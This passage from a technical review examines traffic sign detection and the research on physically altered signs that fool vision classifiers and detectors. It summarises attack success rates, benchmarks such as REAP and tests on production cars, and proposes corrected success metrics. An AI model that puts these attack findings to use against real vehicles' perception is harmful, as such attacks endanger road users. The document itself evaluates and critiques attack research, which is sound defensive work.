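Using several frames works much better. *Monocular Vision based Crowdsourced 3D Traffic Sign Positioning with Unknown Camera Intrinsics* (Chawla, Jukola et al., 2020) tracks a single image point per sign over many frames and calculates where the lines of sight meet. On German driving video, with no prior knowledge of the camera's focal length or lens distortion, the estimated sign positions were off by an average of 0.26 metres relative to the car and 1.38 metres in absolute position. The method doesn't use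 the size of the box, so a box that is too large on every side does no harm if the software uses its centre. Random shifts partly cancel out over many frames, but a shift in the same direction in every frame would not.

### When a loose box is good enough

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* that the form of a detector's output is a central choice because it determines what the rest of the car can do with the result. Their survey lists rule compliance, speed control and route constraints as the main uses of signs. All of these depend on reading the sign correctly, as does a speed limit display, and a loose box is enough for that as long as it contains the whole symbol and no second sign that could cause a misclassification.

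Loose boxes are also adequate for rough maps. The bicycle-map system uses its simple formula because an approximate distance is enough. An error of a metre or two is often acceptable in an inventory of road signs if the signs stand well apart. Signs on the same post are harder to separate. When Dabeer and colleagues matched signs from different journeys, grouping them at a scale of four metres separated the posts but not the signs on each post, so they needed a second pass at one metre. They compared the signs' centres instead of their corners because the centres were less sensitive to noise.

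A car that uses signs to work out its own position needs much more precision. Dabeer and colleagues put the desired accuracy for navigation at 10 centimetres, and the average error of their own map was still larger than that after 25 journeys. A single-image estimate from a box is far less accurate than this for a distant sign. For calibrating a camera, a box is useful only as a starting point for finding the sign's edges.

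## Whether imprecise detection protects against altered signs

Loose boxes make a sign harder to read and to place on a map, but they might also protect against signs altered to deceive a neural network. An attacker has to design the alteration for the image the network will see, and imprecise boxes make that image harder to predict. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. In 2017, two groups disagreed about whether altered signs threaten cars. Much of their dispute concerned the difference between fooling a classifier that receives a cropped sign and fooling a detector that searches the whole scene.

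### Signs that fooled classifiers but not detectors

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered stop signs so that a classifier would label them as speed limit signs. They trained two classifiers, one on American signs and one mainly on German signs. They photographed the altered signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away, and cropped each photograph to the sign by hand.

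Two of the three altered stop signs made the first classifier report the intended speed limit in all 15 photographs, and the third did so in ten. In video from a moving car, one sign did so in every sampled frame and another in 84.8%. The second classifier failed almost as often, in 80% of photographs and 87.5% of video frames. The tests had a good control, because an image counted only if the classifier correctly read an unaltered sign from the same position.

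In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues then ran two pretrained detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos. Both found the stop sign in every photograph. In the videos, they found altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

The paper gives no counts for the videos. It calls the effect too strong to need a significance test and relies on sample frames and links to the footage. Both detectors did worse on small signs, and YOLO stopped detecting them considerably earlier than Faster R-CNN as the signs shrank. Without counts, it is hard to judge how altered and unaltered signs compared at the distances where a car would need to start braking. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical sign that fooled a detector, not that detectors are immune.

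Lu and colleagues' own attempts earlier that year had failed. They had printed small stop signs and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%. YOLO missed most unaltered signs at that distance, so there were few detections left for the alteration to prevent, and the result is weak support for their conclusion that distance destroys the alteration. One alteration, designed for a classifier, worked better from further away. YOLO detected 47% of those signs at half a metre and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered ones.

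### Why a detector might be harder to fool

Lu and colleagues mainly argue that cropping signs by hand removes much of the variation that an alteration would have to survive on the road. When a person crops a sign accurately and software resizes the crop to a standard size, the sign always fills the same part of the image. A more distant sign looks blurrier but no smaller, and much of the effect of a slanted view disappears. A detector's boxes vary, so an altered sign's pattern would appear at different positions and scales within them.

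By the earlier figures, a shifted box with an IoU of 0.53 is off by a sixth of the sign's width. If software resizes its contents to 32 by 32 pixels, the input size of the two classifiers, the pattern lands about five pixels from where the attacker expected it. However, the shift of about 2% estimated for Lee and Kim's detector on clear images would move the pattern by less than one pixel. Misplaced boxes therefore disturb a pattern mainly on small, distant signs, where the camera has already lost much of the detail.

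The second reason is that a detector also uses context outside the box, such as the road behind a sign, which someone who alters the sign can't change. Lu and colleagues' earlier experiment offers some support. When they cropped 100 photographs of unaltered stop signs to the edges of the signs, YOLO's detection rate fell from 30% to 11%. The missing background may explain the drop, but a sign that fills the whole image is also unlike most of the photographs YOLO was trained on.

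A third reason is resolution. The classifiers used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction used at least 64 by 64 pixels, so an attacker might have to control more of the image.

The comparison on the same videos couldn't show which of these reasons mattered, because it changed much more than the boxes. The detectors had different architectures and training images from the classifiers, and a pattern designed for one network often fails on another. The pattern was also meant to produce the label "speed limit 45", which a COCO detector such as this YOLO can't output. The YOLOv7 experiment with green octagons suggests that a detector with a short class list can rely heavily on the outline, which the alterations left intact. The detectors might therefore have resisted the alterations even with perfect boxes.

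The argument that imprecise boxes protect against altered signs also applies better to two-stage detectors than to single-stage ones. In Faster R-CNN, a badly placed region shifts what the second stage classifies. YOLO predicts the box and the class from the same features, so an error in the box doesn't shift the input to the class prediction. The relevant variation for YOLO is where the sign falls on the grid of cells.

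Eykholt and colleagues later tested looser crops by cropping the photographs at random while keeping most of the sign in view. The first classifier gave the attacker's intended speed limit 70% of the time instead of 100%, and the second 60% instead of 80%. But the classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. The looser crops reduced the attacker's control over the error but did little to prevent it. Real detector boxes might be looser or tighter than these crops, but the result counts against the idea that shifts alone make an adversarial pattern ineffective.

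Lu and colleagues wrote that no application needs to classify close-cropped road signs, but a system like that of Ertler and colleagues does almost exactly this. One network detects the sign, and a second classifies the cropped image. Detecting an altered stop sign doesn't help such a system if the classifier then labels the sign as a speed limit.

### Attacks designed for detectors

By December 2017, both groups were designing alterations for detectors. Lu and colleagues found that a tiny change was enough to hide a stop sign from Faster R-CNN in a single image. A pattern that worked across many distances and angles had to change the sign's appearance a great deal. All three of their designs fooled the detector reliably when software inserted them into video, but the physical signs were less successful:

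| Design | Altered sign detected | Real sign nearby detected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65% of frames | 58% of frames |
| Second | 43% | 48% |
| Third, with the most extreme changes | 37% | 74% |

The first two designs had no clear effect. The third halved the detection rate, and the comparison probably understates its effect, because the real sign was smaller and therefore harder to detect. Alterations confined to part of the sign worked only occasionally, even in software. The researchers concluded that predicting the bounding box acts as "a form of natural defense".

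The other group replied the same month in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The note described a video in which YOLOv2 detected an altered stop sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake. It gave no success rates.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) reported their full results in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their first alterations failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the image. Lu and colleagues had predicted this kind of fragility, but it disappeared once the team designed the alterations to allow for changes in position and rotation. The new alterations hid the sign from YOLOv2 in most frames, whether they covered its whole face or only part of it.

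*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) attacked a Faster R-CNN pretrained on COCO, and *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) attacked both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, also with COCO weights. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed or misread the altered stop sign. All the tests used physical signs.

| Study | Detector | Setting | Missed or misread | Unaltered sign in the same test |
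|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Indoors, from 9 m | 85–86% | Not reported |
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Outdoors, from 9 m | 64–73% | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Car park, from about 60 m | Over 99% | Detected in every frame |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Outdoors, 1–25 m | 53% | Not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Outdoors, 1–25 m | 67% | Not reported |

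The car park test is the most convincing, because a real stop sign stood beside the altered one. In three drives, one per design, Faster R-CNN recognised the altered sign as a stop sign in one of 1,217 frames and the real sign in all of them. The frames come from only three slow approaches, at 8 to 24 km/h, so they are far from independent, but ordinary misses can't explain a difference this large.

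The road test used only conspicuous alterations. Chen and colleagues also made subtler versions and photographed both kinds indoors from 15 positions. The detector missed or misread the sign at 73% to 93% of the positions with the conspicuous designs, and at 13% to 53% with the subtler ones.

Zhao and colleagues also filmed from a car on a road, at up to 30 km/h. Their hiding attack, which stops the detector from finding a real sign, worked in 60% to 75% of frames. Their appearing attack, which makes the detector report a stop sign where there is none, worked in 63% to 81%.

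In outdoor tests on YOLOv3, the hiding attack worked better from farther away, succeeding 89% of the time at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres, while the appearing attack worked best close up. The researchers explain the hiding result by the detector's greater ability at short range, which suggests that some of the attack's long-range success comes from the detector's ordinary difficulty with signs that appear small.

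These experiments used detectors trained on everyday photographs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real car would probably not use an off-the-shelf model that also recognises unrelated objects such as sports balls. But training a detector on traffic signs evidently doesn't make it immune to altered ones. In 2022, Jia and colleagues attacked a YOLOv5 system trained on Chinese traffic signs and reported that their altered signs worked outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres, in sun, under cloud and at night.

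### What is left of the 2017 argument

The altered signs in the car park test fooled Faster R-CNN in almost every frame of an approach, contrary to the prediction that loose boxes and changing views would defeat such signs. In 2017, Lu and colleagues thought a pattern that fooled a detector "just occasionally" was more likely to exist than one that worked across many views. Box prediction did not protect Faster R-CNN, even though the argument about shifted boxes is strongest for two-stage models like it.

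An experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests why small disturbances don't help much. They tried two simple filters, one that shrinks and re-enlarges the image and one that smooths out fine detail. Both restored detection for all ten alterations designed for a single image. The filters helped less against two patterns designed to work across many views, raising the number of signs detected from 11 to at most 26 out of 220. Patterns that survive changes in distance and angle also seem to survive mild blurring, and they would probably survive a detection box that is a few pixels off.

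The distinction between classifiers and detectors still holds. As the videos showed, a pattern that fools a classifier on accurate crops may not fool a detector. Fooling a detector from many viewpoints has also generally required more conspicuous changes, so people are more likely to notice and replace the sign.

The argument about context partly survives as well. Zhao and colleagues tested altered stop signs with and without a pole, indoors and outdoors. These are the success rates of the hiding attack on physical signs:

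| Detector | Indoors, no pole | Indoors, with pole | Outdoors, no pole | Outdoors, with pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100% | 92% | 77% | 53% |
| Faster R-CNN | 91% | 75% | 81% | 67% |

For both detectors, the attack worked least often when the sign stood outdoors on a pole, as real signs do. The difference between indoor and outdoor light can't explain the effect of the pole. A sign's surroundings hinder the attack, but attackers can allow for them. When the researchers designed the alteration with realistic surroundings in mind, its success rate outdoors rose from 31% to 53% against YOLOv3 and from 43% to 67% against Faster R-CNN.

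Differences between detectors also offer some protection, since an attacker may not know which model a car uses, but designers can't rely on it. When Eykholt and colleagues ran their outdoor videos through Faster R-CNN, the success rate of the full-face alteration fell from 73% to 40%, and that of the partial one from 64% to 19%. Chen and colleagues tested their photographs on seven other COCO detectors. Six of them still detected a stop sign in all 15 photographs of one design, but three of the seven missed it in most photographs of another. Alterations that Zhao and colleagues designed for Faster R-CNN worked on other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames.

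None of this isolates the effect of imprecise boxes. Researchers could isolate it by running a detector's second stage twice on the same altered signs, once with the regions the detector proposed and once with accurate ones. Even if loose boxes helped, they would be an awkward defence, because training the detector to place boxes more accurately would weaken the protection.

### Tests that still use cropped signs

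Eight years after the dispute, some studies still test altered signs only on classifiers. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) define traffic sign recognition as detection followed by classification, but model it as classification alone. They trained four classifiers on 58 types of sign, with accuracies between 96.8% and 99.4%. For the physical test, they photographed small printed signs from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, at angles of up to 15 degrees, and cropped the photographs before classifying them.

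The altered signs fooled the classifier they were designed for in 78.3% of cases and the other three in 43.3% to 51.7%. All four classifiers read the matching unaltered signs correctly, so ordinary errors don't inflate these figures. The altered signs fooled the classifiers less often at greater distances, and even the longest distance was short for driving. A printed sign 20 centimetres wide seen from 1.5 metres looks as large as a 75-centimetre sign seen from 5.6 metres, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.4 seconds.

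The paper nevertheless presents the method as viable against autonomous driving systems. Its experiments can't establish this, because no detector had to find the signs or place the crops. Results on cropped signs can carry over to cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) showed that signs designed to fool classifiers also fooled a production car. But the videos from 2017 show that such results can fail to carry over, so each new alteration needs a test on whole road scenes. Benchmarks such as REAP make these tests easier.

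## How detector errors distort measured attack success

Testing altered signs in whole road scenes is more realistic than testing them in cropped images, but it makes attack success harder to measure because detectors also miss many unaltered signs. If a detector misses a stop sign with a sticker on it, the sticker may not be the cause.

### Misses that would have happened anyway

Suppose a detector misses 30% of a set of unaltered signs and 50% of the same signs after someone alters them. A researcher who counts every missed altered sign as a success will report that the hiding attack works 50% of the time. But the attacker could only hide the 70% of signs that the detector would otherwise have found. If every clean miss stays a miss, the alteration hid 20 of every 70 such signs, a success rate of about 29%. With *m* as the share of signs missed unaltered and *a* as the share missed altered,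 the corrected rate is

success among detected signs = (a − m)/(1 − m)

The assumption that clean misses stay misses can fail, because an alteration sometimes makes a sign easier to detect. If a share *r* of all signs is missed when clean but detected after the alteration, the numerator becomes a − m + r. In the example, *r* could be anything from 0 to 30%, so the true rate could be between 29% and 71%. The two totals aren't enough to narrow this range, so the researcher has to check whether the detector found each sign before and after the alteration.

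The bias is largest for distant signs. If signs followed the curve that Becker and colleagues measured for small objects, a sticker with no effect would appear to hide the sign in 75% of frames at 74 metres from the example camera, 50% at 48 metres and 25% at 29 metres. An average over a drive would then depend heavily on how far from the sign the filming began.

A weak detector usually lowers the measured success of an appearing attack, because a detector that misses small signs will also miss small fakes. It can also inflate the result. The COCO model in the driver-stress study labelled many kinds of sign as stop signs, and such a model might detect a stop sign on a plain red board. A fair test of an appearing attack therefore needs two controls, a real sign and a board without the attack pattern.

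The rule for what counts as a detection can also inflate the measured success of a hiding attack. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.50, a sign counts as missed if its box is badly placed, and on a 12-pixel sign a shift of just over two pixels on both axes is enough. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, describe the same problem with pedestrians. In their examples, an attack split one box into several or shrank it, and mAP fell almost to zero although the detector still found every person.

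Cao and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if no box overlaps the person at all, and they leave out images in which the detector found nobody to begin with. This makes sense for pedestrians, since a car should brake for any box on a person. For signs, the rule undercounts successful attacks, because a box that touches the edge of a speed limit sign doesn't help the car read the number. A better test would be whether the detector reports the right type of sign in roughly the right place.

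### A benchmark that starts from detected signs

*REAP*, published in 2023, measures attacks on 14,651 real signs in 8,433 street photographs from Mapillary Vistas. Software draws a patch onto each sign to simulate the printed sticker an attacker would use. An attack succeeds if the detector recognises the sign without the patch but misses or misclassifies it with the patch. The success rate excludes signs that the detector fails to recognise without a patch.

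The main version of the benchmark covers the 100 most common sign types. A simpler version, REAP-S, sorts the signs into 11 groups by shape and size, such as circles, octagons, and small, medium and large rectangles. Each group has a standard physical size, which lets the researchers specify patches in inches. The true size of a photographed sign is unknown, so they used American expressway sign sizes, even though the photographs come from around the world.

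To position the patch, software traces the sign's outline, fits an ellipse or polygon to it, and picks four points that determine a perspective transformation, as in Lee and Kim's detector. The researchers checked every outline by eye. They also photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a real patch and compared the real patch's corners with the rendered ones. When they only moved and scaled the patch, which is all an upright box allows, the corners were off by 1.72 pixels on average. Perspective rendering reduced this to 1.13 pixels. People had marked the signs' points by hand for this test, so neither figure includes errors in tracing the outline.

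The software also adjusts the patch to the lighting by compressing its range to fit between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the sign's pixel values. If those percentiles are 0.2 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), black areas of the patch become 0.2 and white areas become 0.6, so the patch keeps only 40% of its contrast.

The researchers tested Faster R-CNN, the single-stage detector YOLOF and the transformer detector DINO, all trained on Mapillary signs. They also tested versions with adversarial training, which adds patched signs to the training images. The table shows results on the 100 sign types for a patch 10 inches (25 centimetres) square. A wrong label counts as a "miss". The last column is calculated from the published averages using the formula above.

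| Detector | Missed without patch | Missed with patch | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 15.4% | 11.6% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 33.7% | 18.7% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 32.0% | 20.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 3.1% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 21.0% | 22.5% | 1.9% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 9.4% | 1.8% | Below zero |

The correction changes the ranking. Of the three ordinary detectors, YOLOF misses the most patched signs, but the patch is more effective against DINO. The patch has almost no effect on the adversarially trained YOLOF, even though that detector misses more patched signs than the ordinary Faster R-CNN.

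The formula fails in the last row. The adversarially trained DINO missed fewer signs with a patch than without one, so some clean misses must have become detections. The researchers suspect the model had overfitted to patches during training.

The researchers also counted attack success sign by sign on REAP-S, which allows a check on the formula. For the ordinary Faster R-CNN, the formula gives 38.0% and the count gives 39.2%. The two also agree to within about a percentage point for the other two ordinary detectors. For the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, however, the formula gives 1.6% and the count gives 5.1%. These results suggest that the formula is a fair substitute for counting only when an attack has a large effect.

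The researchers conclude that patches threaten road signs less than people had believed, which holds for the small patch. But with two patches of 10 by 20 inches, which they compare in size to those in earlier stop sign studies, the ordinary detectors missed 50% to 73% of signs. The adversarially trained YOLOF still missed 58%, while the other two adversarially trained models missed 14% and 4%. The paper's text also understates the small patch's effect in REAP-S. It says misses rose by 8 to 12 percentage points, but the paper's table shows a rise of 23 to 32 points.

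The standard test used the same patch on every sign in a group. Tailoring the patch to each sign raised the success rate against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%. A real attacker can't know in advance exactly how a sign will look to the camera, so 16.0% is closer to an upper bound for this kind of attack.

### Why simpler simulations did not predict the result

Attacks succeeded about twice as often in the kind of simulation common in earlier work as on the real signs in REAP-S. The simulation put a patch on one clean drawing of each sign, rotated the sign by up to 15 degrees and pasted it at a random place in a street photograph. Success against the ordinary Faster R-CNN was 73.1% in the simulation and 39.2% on real signs. For YOLOF the figures were 88.6% and 38.9%, and for DINO 56.9% and 28.0%.

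The simulation also poorly predicted which signs were vulnerable. The table below shows the results for Faster R-CNN and the small patch in eight of the groups. The second column follows from the standard sizes the researchers assigned.

| Sign group | Share of sign covered by patch | Success on drawings | Success on real signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rectangle | 23% | 100.0% | 62.0% |
| Small diamond | 18% | 99.9% | 89.1% |
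| Circle | 15% | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| Inverted triangle | 10% | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| Octagon | 9% | 97.5% | 27.7% |
| Medium rectangle | 9% | 50.8% | 34.0% |
| Large diamond | 8% | 17.0% | 6.1% |
| Large rectangle | 6% | 84.8% | 10.2% |

The patch worked almost every time on drawings of small diamonds, circles and octagons. On real signs, it worked 89% of the time on small diamonds but only 26% to 28% of the time on the circles and octagons. The simulation also ranked large rectangles as much more vulnerable than medium ones, when the reverse was true. It did correctly identify inverted triangles and large diamonds as the hardest targets.

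Lighting explains much of the gap. Leaving out the lighting correction on real signs raised attack success by 14 points against Faster R-CNN and 23 points against YOLOF. Replacing perspective rendering with simple scaling had a much smaller effect, lowering Faster R-CNN's mAP under attack by 3.3 points, compared with 13.9 points for leaving out the lighting correction. Drawings also lack the dirt, shade, branches and variety of sizes found on real roads. The simulation's settings had a large influence too, and changing the range of rotation alone moved the success rate by 20 to 40 points for many signs.

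Misses on clean images can't directly explain the gap, because the researchers set the confidence threshold for drawings so that the detector missed the same share of them as of real signs. But that choice may have widened the gap. If clean drawings are easier to detect, the threshold had to be higher to produce the same share of misses, so a patch would need to lower the detector's confidence only slightly to make it miss a drawing.

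The overall average also hides large differences between groups. For rectangles, success on real signs falls from 62% to 34% to 10% as the sign gets larger and the patch covers less of it. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which counts mistaking a small rectangle for a medium one as a successful attack even though the car has still found a sign. The overall average of 39.2% gives each group equal weight, but more than half of the signs are circles. Weighting the groups by their number of signs lowers the average to about 32%.

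### How the baseline limits recent results

Three recent studies show how much an attack's measured success depends on the detector's performance on ordinary signs. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) tested hiding attacks on two detectors. Their Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 90.8 on German signs at an IoU threshold of 0.50. Their YOLOv8 reached only 64.9 on Mapillary signs, even though they had cut the class list to speed limit and stop signs to raise its score.

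In the best conditions, the attack hid every test sign from both detectors. The researchers chose the 225 Mapillary test images by sign type and size, and they don't mention checking whether YOLOv8 detected each sign without the attack. Correcting for a clean miss rate of m leaves a 100% success rate unchanged, because (1 − m)/(1 − m) is 1. But the attack's contribution still depends on m. If YOLOv8 already missed 20% of these signs, the attack raised the miss rate by 80 percentage points, not 100.

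The correction matters more for the tests from a moving car, where the hiding attack worked in 80% to 86% of frames. Zimmer and colleagues give no miss rate for the unaltered sign on the same drives. If YOLOv8 would have missed the unaltered sign in 30% of frames, the correction would lower the 80% figure to about 71%.

The test images also included only signs larger than 32 by 32 pixels. With the example camera, a 75-centimetre sign is that large only within 26 metres, so the result is weak evidence about signs further away. YOLOv8 had trouble with close signs as well. For the stationary tests, the researchers had to place the camera 7 metres from the sign, instead of the 4 metres they used for classifiers, for the detector to find it. They attribute this to training images in which most signs were small and distant. At 4 metres, ordinary misses could have been counted as successful attacks.

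The opposite bias probably affects the appearing attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested the attack on seven COCO detectors. Faster R-CNN detected the fake stop sign in every frame from 0 to 30 metres. YOLOv4 detected it in every frame within 10 metres, but in only 44% of frames at 15 to 20 metres and 17% at 25 to 30 metres. The researchers suspect YOLOv4 is weak at detecting small objects.

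That is plausible, but the test included no real stop sign for comparison. If YOLOv4 detects a real stop sign in 20% of frames at 25 to 30 metres, the fake works nearly as well as a real sign, whereas a 90% detection rate would mean that YOLOv4 resists the attack well at that range. Small size also can't explain every result, because YOLO11 reported the fake more often at 25 to 30 metres (62% of frames) than at 20 to 25 metres (41%), even though the fake looked smaller.

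Ma and colleagues also tested defences, and one result shows how a weak detector can make an appearing attack look less successful. With a defence called NutNet, the attack succeeded 44% of the time, the lowest rate among the three specialised defences for which they give one. But NutNet also cut the detection of real signs to 4%. With another defence, NAPGuard, the attack succeeded 83% of the time, but the system still detected 97% of real signs. Ranking the two defences by attack success alone would favour NutNet, even though it makes the system miss almost all real signs.

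In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used the best control of the three studies. They switched off their attack device, left it in place, and tested each model again at 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. Nearly all the models made few or no errors with the device off. With it on, YOLO11 made no errors at 5 metres and misread or missed the stop sign in every frame at 15 and 20 metres. Because of the control, ordinary trouble with distant signs can't explain this increase.

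A ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet was wrong in every frame at 15 and 20 metres with the device on, but it also made errors at these distances in the control, with the device off. Kühr and colleagues don't say how many, so we can't tell how much of the 100% error rate the attack caused.

The choice of models also limits the study's conclusions. Only the classifiers trained on German signs could recognise a 30 km/h sign, so the researchers tested the COCO and ImageNet models on stop signs alone. The study's only two detectors, YOLO11 and Faster R-CNN, were both COCO models, so it provides no evidence about detecting speed limit signs. Its evidence about stop signs is mixed. The researchers tried two versions of the attack at each of the four distances, and Faster R-CNN failed in only one of these eight tests. Each test was a 30-second video from a fixed position, so its hundreds of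 frames are nearly identical and amount to little more than one observation.

### What a sound evaluation reports

An evaluation should report the detection of unaltered signs at each distance alongside the results for altered ones. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, report attack results separately for different viewing conditions, such as distance and angle, and the results for unaltered signs need the same breakdown. The simplest way to compare the two is to subtract the miss rate for unaltered signs from the miss rate for altered ones. This difference, the attack gain, answers a different question from the corrected success rate, as this invented example shows:

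| Distance | Missed unaltered | Missed altered | Attack gain | Success among detected signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 25% |
| 25 m | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 25% |
| 10 m | 4% | 28% | 24 points | 25% |

At every distance, this attack hides a quarter of the signs that the detector would otherwise have found. But the raw miss rate is highest far away and the gain is highest close up, so either measure alone makes the attack seem to work better at some distances than others. The gain better measures how much the attack adds to the car's total misses, while the conditional rate better measures how well the detector resists. Readers can calculate the gain if an evaluation publishes both miss rates, but calculating the exact conditional rate requires matched images.

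In a digital benchmark, researchers can easily test the detector on the same photograph with and without a patch. On a road, no two frames are identical, so they have to compare altered and unaltered signs at the same distance, angle and light. The 2018 car park test of altered stop signs came close to this because a real sign stood beside the altered one.

*REAP* shows each sign in a single photograph, not in a sequence as a car approaches. Yuan and Zhang instead build a 3D model of a real place from photographs and render the patched object from many positions. In seven real scenes, the rendered patches' success rates were 99.3% consistent with those of physical patches, compared with 93.5% for patches pasted flat onto images. Flat pasting did worst in close side views, where it predicted high success for patches that almost never worked in reality.

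Results should also report sign shape and size, with size given both as the sign's width in pixels when it reaches the network and as the share of its face that the patch covers. *REAP* publishes the distribution of its signs' pixel sizes but reports success only by sign group, so it can't show whether a patch works better on a sign 20 pixels wide or one 100 pixels wide. Each group also needs enough separate signs. REAP-S has 7,971 circles but only 133 pentagons, and the small patch's success against YOLOF on pentagons ranged from 41% to 84% depending on which of four standard attack procedures the researchers used.

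## From single frames to what the vehicle does

A detector that misses a sign in one frame usually processes another a fraction of a second later, and one correct reading is enough if it comes in time. We therefore can't tell from a per-frame miss rate, even one corrected for signs the detector would have missed anyway, whether the car will display a speed limit or stop at a stop sign. Researchers have studied this by driving production cars past altered signs and by simulating everything from the detector to the brakes.

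### Altered signs and production cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Car 1 recognises stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognise speed limits, and Car 2 recognises both, which makes five pairings of car and sign. All the speed limit signs showed 25 mph (40 km/h). The researchers don't reveal which model each car number refers to.

On each pairing, the researchers tried three published hiding attacks, by Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues. An attacker can't see inside a production car's software, so they design the pattern on an open detector, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the car. The researchers used two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and drove past the sign three times for each of the 30 combinations of pairing, attack and surrogate. None of the original teams had released code, so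 the researchers rebuilt the attacks and checked that they worked about as well as reported, or better, on open detectors.

They judged success by the car's display. A hiding attack succeeded if the display didn't show the stop sign before the car passed it, or didn't show the new speed limit as the car passed the sign.

| Attack | Surrogate | Transfer rate in original paper | Stop sign, Car 1 | Stop sign, Car 2 | Speed limit, Cars 2, 3 and 4 |
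|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Jia and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

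Every car recognised the unaltered signs in every run. Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, each in all three runs. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% on detectors the patterns weren't designed for. The published rates also ranked the attacks incorrectly. The attack with the highest rate never worked, while the one with the lowest rate, when designed on Faster R-CNN, hid Car 2's stop sign in all three runs.

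Three runs are very few, since an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three about 6% of the time. The speed limit result is firmer, because all 54 drives failed. The researchers estimate that their sample represents at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but that is generous because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

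Nobody outside the companies knows why the attack made Car 2 miss stop signs but not speed limit signs. Wang and colleagues speculate that the maker may have tuned stop sign detection differently or may use an older model. In 2019, Morgulis and colleagues fooled speed limit recognition in other cars with a different kind of attack, which changes the limit the car reads.

### Cars that remember a sign

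One possible reason for the low success rate is spatial memorization, in which a car remembers a detected sign until passing it.

To test whether the cars kept signs in memory, the researchers parked each car and held up an unaltered sign at the roadside for one or three seconds. They hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still responded as if the sign were there, even when it had been shown for one second and hidden for 60. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds of it leaving view, so tracking can't explain this. Car 1 never responded to the stop sign after it was hidden.

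Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. Car 1 had no memory and resisted all six stop sign combinations, while Car 2 had memory and was the only car on which any attack worked. Differences between the production software and the surrogates must also matter, and the test can't separate the two causes. Still, because many cars have memory, an average over frames is the wrong score for them.

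### Every chance or just one

If a car keeps detected signs in memory, a hiding attack must succeed every time the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues defined two metrics based on this difference, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks.

Let *d* be the distance from which the detector can find the unaltered sign, *v* the car's speed, and *t* the shortest time in which the car can store a sign. The car covers *vt* metres in that time, so it gets m = d/(vt) chances during the approach. Researchers usually report attack success in *n* distance bands, and *f*ᵢ is the average success per frame in band *i*. Each band then contains m/n chances, and the metrics multiply over the bands:

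SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

Suppose the car gets ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each chance hides it all ten times with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A false sign that the detector accepts 5% of the time at each chance is accepted at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. The false sign is therefore more likely to succeed overall, even though its success rate per chance is 18 times lower.

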